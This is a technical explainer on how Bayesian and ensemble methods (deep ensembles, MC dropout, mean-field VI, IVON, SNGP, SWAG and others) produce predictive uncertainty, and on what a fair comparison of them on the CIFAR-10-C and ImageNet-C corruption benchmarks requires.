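# Comparing Bayesian and ensemble uncertainty methods on corrupted images: what a fair comparison requires

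## Corrupted image tests and predictive uncertainty

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed list of classes such as "frog", "ship" or "truck". For each image, it produces a probability for every class. People who act on the result often need these probabilities as much as the predicted class. For example, a hospital might send a scan for a second reading whenever the top probability is low. Researchers have proposed many methods for making the probabilities trustworthy. Deep ensembles average the outputs of several networks. Monte Carlo dropout and mean-field variational inference follow Bayesian statistics in treating a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as uncertain. SNGP uses a single network with a different kind of output layer.

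A common way to rank these methods is to score them on photographs that software has damaged with noise, blur, fog and the like. Two collections of such photographs, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, dominate this work. Most studies of how well probabilities hold up on unfamiliar images use nothing else, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*

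### Predictive distributions and calibration

The probabilities that a classifier assigns to all the classes for one image make up its *predictive distribution*. The network first computes one raw number $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function then turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities $p_k$ each lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The prediction is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the *confidence*. If the only classes were frog, bird and cat, raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0 would give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the prediction would be "frog" with a confidence of 0.67.

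A classifier is *calibrated* when its confidence matches its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class, $y$ for the true class and $\hat{p}$ for the confidence,

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

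A stricter definition of calibration covers the whole predictive distribution. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) use an example in *Beyond Overconfidence*: among all images to which a network gives a particular class a probability of 0.4, about 40% should belong to that class, whether or not it was the top choice. Their own measurements follow the usual practice of considering only the top class.

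Calibration describes a group of predictions, since a single photograph either shows a frog or does not. It also depends on which images make up the group, so a network can be calibrated on clear photographs and badly off on foggy ones. And it does not require the network to be any good. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, and a classifier that gave each of them a probability of 0.1 for every image would be perfectly calibrated and useless, a weakness that Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*

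### Why networks make confident errors

Small neural networks of the 1990s and 2000s were often well calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared one of them, a five-layer LeNet, with a 110-layer ResNet on an image dataset with 100 classes. The LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

Training is part of the explanation. It lowers a loss, usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. In the three-class example, doubling the raw outputs to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability of "frog" from 0.67 to 0.87. For a training image that does show a frog, the loss drops from 0.41 to 0.14, although the predicted class is the same. On new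 images, the network gets some answers wrong, and it becomes more confident in those too.

Image corruption makes softmax confidence less reliable. The softmax function returns probabilities that sum to 1 for any input, including images unlike any in the training set. Ordinary training shapes the raw outputs on clean images only, so nothing in it forces the gaps between them to shrink when noise or fog hides the object. If corruption pushes one class's raw output far above the others, confidence is high whether or not that class is correct.

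In *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a Transformer, a common type of network. They trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on CIFAR-10-C without retraining. The table shows the plain network's results, averaged over five runs and, for the damaged images, also over 19 kinds of damage. Severity is the strength of the damage. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping the images by confidence.

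| Images | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.5% | 0.065 |
| Severity 1 | 68.1% | 0.079 |
| Severity 2 | 63.7% | 0.106 |
| Severity 3 | 60.5% | 0.131 |
| Severity 4 | 56.4% | 0.164 |
| Severity 5 | 50.3% | 0.209 |

Accuracy fell by 21 percentage points from the clean images to severity 5. If the calibration error is entirely overconfidence, average confidence fell roughly a third as much, from about 0.78 to about 0.71.

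Some newer networks become better calibrated as images become more corrupted. Hekler and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers on corrupted images at all five severities. The three older designs (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) grew more overconfident as severity rose. The three newer ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were underconfident on clean images, and their calibration error shrank as the corruption got worse, even though their accuracy fell. On clean images, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the Vision Transformer. Both patterns occurred because corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy in every network. In a network that starts out underconfident, this brings confidence closer to accuracy.

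The researchers suspect that this behaviour in the newer networks comes more from their training, especially pretraining on very large collections of similar images, than from their design. When they retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted those images, calibration error again rose along with classification error.

### How CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are built

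Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced both collections in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They started with the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 labelled photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 larger ones in 1,000 classes. They altered each image with algorithms that imitate common kinds of damage, and kept its original label.

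There are 15 main corruption types in four groups, plus one extra type for each group:

| Group | Main types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

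Most of the corruption types have a counterpart in ordinary photography. Gaussian noise appears in low light, motion blur comes from a moving camera, and spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens. Each type comes in five severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions across the 15 main types and 95 across all 19. CIFAR-10-C therefore has 50,000 images per type, 750,000 for the main types and 950,000 in all. ImageNet-C has 250,000 images per type, 3.75 million for the main types and 4.75 million in all. These totals overstate the variety of the images, because all 950,000 CIFAR-10-C images derive from the same 10,000 photographs.

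The file layout makes it easy to follow one image across severity levels. *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), the download page for the smaller collection, describes one file per corruption type, starting with the whole test set at severity 1 and ending with it at severity 5. The 100th image in the clean test set is therefore number 100, 10,100, 20,100, 30,100 and 40,100 in the impulse noise file. All corruption types share one label file.

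Impulse noise changes randomly chosen colour values to the lowest or highest possible value, which leaves bright and dark specks. The software library YAMLE includes an adapted copy of the original code with the exact strengths. The small frog picture has 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). The code overwrites about 1% of them (some 31 values) at severity 1, then 2%, 3% and 5% at the next three levels, and 7% (about 215 values) at severity 5. All five corrupted versions keep the label "frog".

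For ImageNet-sized images, the shares of values overwritten are 3, 6, 9, 17 and 27%, damage that Hendrycks and Dietterich describe as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". By this measure, severity 5 in CIFAR-10-C is close to severity 2 in ImageNet-C. Gaussian noise has a similar mismatch: on a 0-to-1 colour scale, its standard deviation at severity 5 is 0.10 in CIFAR-10-C and 0.38 in ImageNet-C. Equal amounts of noise may not be equally hard to see through at both sizes, because a small image has less detail to lose. Still, a severity number only ranks the strengths of one corruption type within one collection.

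Corruption types also differ greatly in difficulty. A standard ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean ImageNet images. Calculated from the error rates that Hendrycks and Dietterich report, the model's average error over the five severities is about 32% for brightness changes and about 71% for Gaussian noise.

Many of the algorithms are partly random, so each image gets its own fog pattern, for example. A fair test needs the same corrupted images for everyone, which is why Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute finished files. In their instructions, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, they strongly prefer these files to corruptions generated during a test. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, has its own version of ImageNet-C, which users generate from the original photographs with the randomness fixed. Two studies that both report "ImageNet-C"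 results may therefore have used slightly different images.

Under the collections' rules, researchers should also not train a network on the 15 main corruptions, and should state clearly if they do. They may use other distortions and routine augmentation, such as cropping and mirroring the training images. The four extra types are for validation, which means choosing a method's settings without using the main test. Later studies have often included these extra types in the test. Hekler and colleagues and Mahfoozi and colleagues each used 19 types, and Ovadia and colleagues used 16.

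Hendrycks and Dietterich designed the collections to measure how often classifiers make mistakes. Their summary score uses error rates, not predicted probabilities. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues used the same images to compare the predictive distributions of several uncertainty methods.

### Damaged images and images of unknown classes

A damaged image of a frog should still be classified as "frog", which is still one of the classifier's classes. Statisticians call this situation *covariate shift*, meaning that the inputs come from a different distribution than in training while the relation between input and label stays the same. The corruption collections only approximate this, since every damaged image keeps the label of the clean photograph even where the damage has hidden the object. Because each image has a known label, researchers can compute accuracy and calibration just as they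 would on clean images. Ovadia and colleagues expect accuracy to fall as the damage increases, and ideally the predictive distribution becomes correspondingly more uncertain, so that calibration doesn't change. For example, a classifier that is right on half of the images at severity 5 should have an average confidence near 0.5 there.

Images of unknown classes pose a different problem from corrupted images, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on the other. Ovadia and colleagues showed their CIFAR-10 classifiers photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. No CIFAR-10 class is correct for a house number, so accuracy and calibration have no meaning, and the researchers could only check whether the classifiers spread their probability widely instead of settling on one class. Some methods for detecting such images also train on examples from outside the known classes,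 which makes them hard to compare with methods that never see any.

Uncertainty about the label (*aleatoric* uncertainty) comes from the image itself. For example, blur can remove the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. More training data would not remove this uncertainty. Uncertainty about the model (*epistemic* uncertainty) comes from not knowing which network weights are right, and more relevant data can reduce it.

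### What a ranking has to hold equal

Mahfoozi and colleagues reported a calibration error of 0.160 for their new method at corruption severity 5, against 0.207 for SNGP and 0.209 for the plain network. All the methods used the same network design and training procedure, so neither can account for the difference. But their main table of results on corrupted images omits deep ensembles. It also omits a plain network whose confidence was corrected after training, an alternative that needs little extra computation and that they had tried on clean images. It is therefore unclear how much of the new method's lead would remain against these two.

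Before crediting a method for scoring better than another on corrupted images, researchers must make the comparison fair. They need scores that suit the purpose, averaged over the same corruption types and severities. The methods need the same network architecture and training images, equal tuning effort, and the same opportunity to have their confidence corrected after training. They must also use comparable amounts of memory and of computation for training and prediction. Finally, each method needs enough independent runs, with the variation between them reported, to distinguish a real difference from luck.

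## How each method produces its probabilities

Most of the methods in these comparisons average the predictions of several sets of network weights, and they differ mainly in how they obtain those sets. SNGP instead uses one set of weights and lowers the confidence for images unlike the training images. Both approaches are meant to approximate the same quantity from Bayesian statistics.

### The Bayesian model average

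Ordinary training ends with one set of weights, $\hat{w}$, and the classifier's predictive distribution for an image $x$ is $p(y \mid x, \hat{w})$. But a large network can fit its training images about equally well with many sets of weights. These may give similar predictions for a clear photograph of a frog and different predictions for a foggy one. Using only $\hat{w}$ hides those differences.

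A Bayesian treatment starts from a *prior* $p(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights before training. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the training data $\mathcal{D}$, which consists of images $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, to give the *posterior*:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(w)\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

Weights have a high posterior density if they fit the labels well and are plausible under the prior. The *Bayesian model average* takes the predictive distribution of every possible set of weights and weights each one by its posterior density:

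$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

This integral has one dimension for each weight, and a ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights, so nobody can compute it exactly. The usual substitute is to choose a simpler distribution $q(w)$ that approximates the posterior, draw $S$ sets of weights from it, and average their predictions:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s), \qquad w_s \sim q(w)$$

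Ordinary training also fits this scheme, as Wilson and Izmailov (2020) explain in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*. In this case, $q$ puts all the probability on the single point $\hat{w}$, so the average has only one term.

They also argue that a good average does not require an accurate approximation of the posterior. If two sets of weights give the same probabilities for every image, the second adds nothing to the first. The most useful sets fit the training data well but give different probabilities for new images.

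### Deep ensembles

To build a deep ensemble, a researcher trains the same network design $M$ times. Each training starts from new random weights and goes through the images in a new random order. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, give five to ten members as the typical size. At prediction, every member processes the image, and the ensemble averages their probabilities with equal weight:

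$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \hat{w}_m)$$

Suppose that three members process a foggy photograph of a frog:

| | Frog | Bird | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Member 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Member 3 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The ensemble predicts "frog" with a confidence of 0.60, although no member has a confidence below 0.70. An ensemble's confidence equals the average confidence of its members when they all favour the same class, and is lower when they disagree. If corruption makes the members disagree more often, the ensemble's confidence drops further below that average. If all three made the same confident mistake, averaging would not correct it.

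Averaging also helps with the logarithmic training loss, which is 0.51 for the ensemble here and 0.69 on average for its members. An ensemble's loss is never higher than its members' average, though its best member may still have a lower loss. Averaging the members' raw outputs before the softmax would change the result slightly, giving "frog" a probability of 0.64 instead of 0.60.

In the Bayesian scheme, the $q$ of a deep ensemble consists of $M$ separate points. Wilson and Izmailov argue that these points are valuable because they usually lie in different *basins*, regions of weight space from which training leads to different solutions. However, nothing in the training forces the members apart, and Seligmann and colleagues remark that the method basically relies on the hope that they will end up in different places.

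Wilson and Izmailov tested the idea on a regression problem with a single input. The problem was small enough for them to compute a nearly exact Bayesian model average with 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling algorithm. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to this average than mean-field variational inference, which explores one basin. The variational method was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data, and drawing more samples from it barely helped. The result illustrates the argument, but one small regression problem cannot establish how the methods compare on images.

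### Monte Carlo dropout

*Dropout* is a training technique against overfitting. At each training step, it sets a random share of the units in a layer to zero and scales up the others, so that the expected signal stays the same. Most users turn it off once training is over. With MC dropout, they leave it on and run the trained network $S$ times on each image, with a new random mask $b_s$ each time:

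$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \hat{w}, b_s)$$

The mask determines which units are off, so each pass uses a slightly different network. Together the passes resemble an ensemble whose members share their weights. Ten passes are a common choice, and *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced SNGP, used that number.

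The dropout rate controls how much the passes differ. At a rate of 0.1, a unit with output $a$ contributes nothing in one pass out of ten, on average, and $a/0.9$ in the others. Its mean contribution is still $a$, and the standard deviation is $a/3$.

Users normally set the dropout rate in advance. A posterior narrows as training data accumulate, but a fixed dropout rate produces the same relative noise in each unit after a thousand training images as after a million. Seligmann and colleagues report that critics have denied that MC dropout is truly Bayesian, but that it does perform a form of variational inference when the rate is also learned during training. The placement of the dropout layers also matters, because only the units in those layers vary. A network without dropout layers needs them added before the method can work.

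### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference (VI) uses optimisation to search for a good $q$. In the mean-field version, $q$ gives each weight $w_j$ its own Gaussian with mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and treats the weights as independent. Training then adjusts two numbers per weight instead of one.

The quantity to maximise is the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO:

$$\text{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\Big[\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\Big] - \text{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

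The first term rewards weights that fit the training labels. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it penalises $q$ for moving away from the prior. Maximising the ELBO brings $q$ closer to the posterior because of an identity:

$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) = \text{ELBO}(q) + \text{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\big)$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so any increase in the ELBO reduces the divergence from the posterior by the same amount.

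Training needs gradients with respect to $m_j$ and $\sigma_j$, but the network runs on randomly drawn weights. The *reparameterisation trick* solves this by separating the randomness from the numbers to be learned:

$$w_j = m_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j, \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

A weight with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.10 takes the value 0.42 if $\epsilon_j$ is 1.2, and 0.25 if it is −0.5. Once the software has drawn $\epsilon_j$, the weight is a deterministic function of $m_j$ and $\sigma_j$. If the training loss has gradient $g_j$ with respect to the weight, its gradient is $g_j$ with respect to the mean and $g_j\epsilon_j$ with respect to the standard deviation, before adding the KL term's contribution. After training, the user draws $S$ complete sets of weights and averages their predictions.

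#### Flipout

Networks train on small groups of images called mini-batches. Drawing new noise for every weight and every image would take too much memory, so all the images in a mini-batch typically share one draw. Their gradients then contain the same random error, and a larger mini-batch does little to average it out. *Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to reduce this shared error.

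The software draws one noise matrix $\Delta W$ per layer for the whole mini-batch. For each image $n$, it also draws two vectors of random signs, $r_n$ and $s_n$, whose entries are +1 or −1. As *Bayesian neural networks for weak solution of PDEs with uncertainty quantification* (2021) describes, it multiplies the shared noise by a matrix made from these signs:

$$\Delta W_n = \Delta W \circ r_n s_n^{\top}$$

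The symbol $\circ$ means multiplication entry by entry. The matrix $r_n s_n^{\top}$ has *rank one*, which means that two vectors determine all its entries. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million random numbers for $\Delta W$, and after that only 2,000 signs per image. The software never has to build $\Delta W_n$, because

$$\Delta W_n x_n = r_n \circ \big(\Delta W (s_n \circ x_n)\big)$$

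*PUREPath* (2024) states that flipping the signs is harmless provided that the noise in different weights is independent and its distribution is symmetric around zero. Mean-field Gaussians meet both conditions. The noise for any single image has the same distribution as before, but the errors of different images are no longer correlated. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, the gradient variance was inversely proportional to the mini-batch size, as it would be with fully independent noise.

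#### Why deep residual networks are difficult

A residual network consists of blocks that each compute a correction and add it to their own input. This design made very deep networks trainable, but mean-field VI has long worked poorly on large networks. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) lists several explanations for this poor performance from earlier research, including noisy gradients, the lack of a good prior, and problems with the relative weight of the two ELBO terms.

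A rough calculation shows how the prior can cause trouble. For a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the KL penalty for one weight is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(m_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1\big) - \ln \sigma_j$$

A weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 has a penalty of 1.81. A ResNet-50 has about 20 weights for each of the 1.28 million ImageNet training images, so at that precision the total penalty is about 36 per image. Perfect classification would improve the first term by only 6.9 per image over random guessing among the 1,000 classes, which is too little to make up for the penalty. The ELBO is therefore higher if most weights stay close to the prior, where they are mainly noise, and the network underfits its training data.

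Researchers can choose a narrower prior or multiply the KL term by a factor below 1. Seligmann and colleagues tried factors of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 on small tables of numerical data, and lower factors generally worked better. But a factor below 1 changes the target, so $q$ no longer approximates the original posterior.

Noise also accumulates with depth, because every block computes its correction with noisy weights and adds it to the signal. Many residual networks use *batch normalisation*, which rescales the signals in a layer with averages stored during training. Newly drawn weights produce different signals, so the stored averages may be wrong. Wilson and Izmailov recompute the averages for every draw. Seligmann and colleagues instead take them from the current batch of test images. On one set of medical images from unfamiliar sources, this change alone removed the loss of accuracy, whichever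 uncertainty method they used. A comparison should therefore compute the averages the same way for every method.

Seligmann and colleagues applied variational inference (VI) to only the last layer in their five tasks with pretrained networks. A method labeled "variational inference" can therefore treat anywhere from a few thousand weights to all of them as random.

#### Natural-gradient methods such as IVON

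Standard VI treats $m_j$ and $\sigma_j$ as two unrelated numbers and adjusts both by gradient descent. *Natural-gradient* methods take into account how a change in either number alters the whole distribution. IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), which Shen and colleagues developed for large networks, obtains the standard deviations from the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as a weight moves. For each weight, a training step goes as follows:

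1. Draw a value $w = m + \sigma\epsilon$ and compute the gradient $\hat{g}$ of the loss on a mini-batch.
2. Estimate the curvature as $\hat{\kappa} = \hat{g}\,(w - m)/\sigma^2$.
3. Update a running average $g$ of the gradients and a running average $\kappa$ of the curvatures.
4. Set the new mean and standard deviation, where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\delta$ is a small constant that represents the prior, and $N$ is the number of training images:

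$$m \leftarrow m - \alpha\,\frac{g + \delta m}{\kappa + \delta}, \qquad \sigma \leftarrow \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(\kappa + \delta)}}$$

The estimate in step 2 works because the gradient near $m$ is roughly its value at $m$ plus the curvature times $(w - m)$. Multiplying by $(w - m)/\sigma^2$ and averaging over many draws removes the value at $m$ and leaves the curvature. An individual estimate can be negative, so the update of $\kappa$ includes an extra term that keeps $\kappa$ positive.

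With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a weight with $\kappa + \delta = 0.002$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the loss is a hundred times more sharply curved, the standard deviation is 0.01. Weights therefore vary less the more strongly they affect the fit.

Shen and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and tested it on clean images:

| Training and prediction | Accuracy | Calibration error |
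|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 74.2% | 0.137 |
| IVON, using only the means | 75.2% | 0.136 |
| IVON, averaging 64 draws | 75.8% | 0.030 |

Nearly all of the improvement in calibration came from averaging predictions over draws from the Gaussians. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with IVON reached an accuracy of 77.5% and a calibration error of 0.022, compared with 76.6% and 0.038 for ordinary gradient descent. These results show that a Gaussian for every weight can work in a deep residual network, although they do not include corrupted images. A poor result for an older version of mean-field VI may therefore be due more to the training algorithm than to the Gaussian approximation. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) also uses IVON and averages over draws from the Gaussians.

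### SNGP

SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, makes one network's confidence depend on how far an image is from the training data. Liu, Lin and colleagues call this property *distance awareness*. A predictive distribution has it if some measure of its uncertainty, $u(x)$, always rises with the distance $d$ between the image and the training set:

$$u(x) = v\big(d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{train}})\big), \qquad v \text{ increasing}$$

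The distance between two images should reflect what they show. Shifting a photograph of a frog by two pixels changes many pixel values, but the photograph still shows the same frog.

An ordinary network doesn't necessarily become less confident when an image is unlike its training data. Its hidden layers convert the image into a list of numbers $h(x)$, the *representation*, and its last layer computes each raw output as a weighted sum of these numbers. Confidence therefore depends on how far the representation lies from the boundaries between classes. If corruption doubled every number in the representation, the raw outputs would double too (ignoring constant terms), and confidence would rise even if the image resembled nothing in the training set.

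SNGP changes the hidden layers to roughly preserve distances between images, and the output layer to respond to distances between representations.

#### Hidden layers: spectral normalisation

The *spectral norm* of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. After each training step, SNGP estimates this number by *power iteration*. Starting from a vector $u$, the software computes

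$$v = \frac{W^{\top}u}{\lVert W^{\top}u\rVert}, \qquad u = \frac{Wv}{\lVert Wv\rVert}, \qquad \hat{s} = u^{\top}Wv$$

Repeating these steps turns $v$ towards the direction that $W$ stretches most, and $\hat{s}$ approaches the spectral norm. If $\hat{s}$ exceeds a chosen bound $c$, the software multiplies $W$ by $c/\hat{s}$. For instance, with a bound of 6 and an estimate of 9, it shrinks every weight by a third. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) found one iteration per training step sufficient in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*.

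In a residual network, such a bound can limit how much distances change. Suppose the correction each block computes changes by at most $a$ times as much as the block's input, with $a$ below 1. After $B$ blocks, the distance between two representations is then at least $(1-a)^B$ and at most $(1+a)^B$ times the original distance. For ten blocks and $a = 0.1$, these factors are 0.35 and 2.6. For $a = 0.5$, they are 0.001 and 58, so two very different images can end up with almost the same representation.

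Liu and colleagues set $c$ to 6 for their image classifiers, well above the range in which this guarantee holds, so spectral normalisation encourages distance preservation in these networks but does not ensure it. They chose the looser bound because the estimate is imprecise for convolutional layers, other parts of the network rescale the signals, and tight bounds reduce accuracy. They also consider strictly preserving distances undesirable, since a classifier has to discard some information.

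#### Output layer: an approximate Gaussian process

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. Here it describes which raw outputs are plausible for each representation, and it ties the outputs of similar images together. The strength of the tie between two images is

$$k(x, x') = \exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert^2\big)$$

The similarity between two representations is 1 when they are identical, 0.61 at a distance of 1, and 0.01 at a distance of 3. An exact calculation requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every training image, which is impractical for large datasets.

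SNGP approximates the similarity with *random Fourier features*. The software draws a matrix $A$ from a standard Gaussian and a vector $b$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, and never changes them afterwards. It then converts each representation into $R$ new numbers, usually 1,024:

$$\phi(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{R}}\,\cos\big(A\,h(x) + b\big)$$

The dot product of two images' feature vectors is approximately $k(x, x')$. The raw output for class $k$ is $z_k = \phi(x)^{\top}\beta_k$, and ordinary training learns the output weights $\beta_k$ together with the hidden layers.

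To find out how uncertain the output weights are, SNGP uses a *Laplace approximation*. This places a Gaussian at the trained weights and takes its width from the curvature of the log posterior at that point. In the last pass through the training data, the software adds up the *precision matrix*, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$:

$$\Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{i,k}(1 - p_{i,k})\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^{\top}$$

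Here $p_{i,k}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ for training image $i$. Each image increases the precision in the direction of its own features. The increase is largest when the probability is 0.5 and almost zero when it is close to 0 or 1. For tasks with many classes, Liu and colleagues replace the separate matrices with a single shared matrix that uses each image's highest probability.

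#### Prediction

A new image goes through the network once. This produces its raw outputs and a variance:

$$\text{var}(x) = \phi(x)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\phi(x)$$

Suppose that the features have length 1. If many training images have similar features, the precision in that direction might be 100, which gives a variance of 0.01. For an image whose features point in a direction without training images, the precision is still 1, and so is the variance. SNGP then shrinks the raw outputs according to the variance:

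$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\text{logit}(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\text{var}(x)}}\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\pi}{8}$$

SNGP divides each image's raw outputs, or logits, by a number that grows with its variance estimate for that image. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0, confidence is 0.67 at a variance near zero, 0.62 at a variance of 1, and 0.50 at a variance of 8. The size of the variance depends on a scale factor that users fit on held-out images. When all classes share one variance, the division never changes the predicted class. Temperature scaling also leaves the predicted class unchanged, but it divides the logits of all images by the same number.

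The formula approximates the average of the softmax probabilities over random raw outputs. The 2020 version of SNGP instead estimated this average by drawing ten random sets of raw outputs. In 2022, Liu and colleagues found that the two approaches performed similarly. Sampling also needs only one pass through the hidden layers.

Liu, Lin and colleagues tested the design on artificial data with two input dimensions, where they could plot uncertainty everywhere. Deep ensembles and MC dropout made confident predictions for points far from the training data if those points were also far from the class boundary. A Gaussian process output layer without spectral normalisation had much the same problem. Only the full method came close to an exact Gaussian process. On corrupted photographs, SNGP's success depends on how the corruption changes the representation. If fog makes the representation of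 a frog resemble that of a clean ship, the variance stays low and SNGP makes a confident but wrong prediction.

### Related methods

**BatchEnsemble** reduces the memory that an ensemble needs. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, give all members one shared weight matrix $W$ per layer, and each member $i$ gets two short vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$:

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^{\top}$$

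BatchEnsemble has the same structure as Flipout, but it learns the vectors during training, and each pair belongs to a member instead of an image. At prediction, the software copies every image $M$ times into one batch so that all members process it together, then averages their probabilities. Because the members share a matrix, four of them add only about 10% to the parameters of a ResNet-32, but sharing also limits how much they can differ. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues found them nearly identical in a small network (*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, 2026).

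**SWAG** (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) uses the path that the weights take near the end of ordinary training. The software saves the weights $K$ times during the last passes through the data and fits a Gaussian to these snapshots:

$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}\Big(\bar{w},\ \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \tfrac{1}{2(K-1)}\,\hat{D}\hat{D}^{\top}\Big)$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the average of the snapshots, $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ holds the variance of each weight, and the columns of $\hat{D}$ are the snapshots' deviations from the average. These deviations let SWAG capture some of the ways weights vary together, which mean-field VI does not. Seligmann and colleagues used 30 snapshots for most tasks. At prediction, the user draws sets of weights from $q$ and averages the resulting probabilities. These draws all come from a single basin, so Wilson and Izmailov proposed **MultiSWAG**, which trains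 several networks independently, fits a SWAG Gaussian to each, and averages over draws from all of them. They took 20 draws per network. Their variant MultiSWA needs less computation because it uses only the average weights $\bar{w}$ of each network.

**Last-layer Laplace** can turn an existing network into a partly Bayesian one. The user freezes the hidden layers and makes one pass through the training data to measure the curvature of the log posterior at the trained last-layer weights $\hat{\beta}$. The inverse of the curvature matrix $H$ serves as the covariance:

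$$q(\beta) = \mathcal{N}(\hat{\beta},\ H^{-1})$$

Seligmann and colleagues drew last-layer weights from this Gaussian and averaged the predictions. SNGP does the same calculation on its random Fourier features. Last-layer Laplace uses the network's original representation, without spectral normalisation, so if the hidden layers map a corrupted image of a frog and a clean image of a ship to the same representation, both images get the same uncertainty.

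### What each method adds to an ordinary network

In the table, $P$ is the number of weights in the ordinary network, $M$ the number of members, $S$ the number of random draws and $K$ the number of snapshots. The second column shows how many numbers a user must store for prediction, beyond the original $P$.

| Method | Extra stored numbers | Passes per image | Main extra settings | Forced changes to the network |
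|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | $(M-1)P$ | $M$ | $M$ | None |
| MC dropout | None | $S$ | Dropout rate, $S$ | Dropout layers, if it has none |
| Mean-field VI | $P$ standard deviations | $S$ | Prior, weight of the KL term, initial standard deviations, $S$ | Layers with random weights |
| IVON | $P$ standard deviations | $S$ | Initial curvature, $S$ | None; new training algorithm |
| SNGP | Random features, new output weights, one or more $R \times R$ covariance matrices | 1 | Bound $c$, variance scale | Normalised hidden weights, new output layer |
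| BatchEnsemble | Two vectors per layer and member | $M$, in one large batch | $M$, initial vectors | Member vectors in each layer |
| SWAG | About $(K+1)P$ | $S$ | Snapshot schedule, $K$, $S$ | None, but batch normalisation needs new averages |
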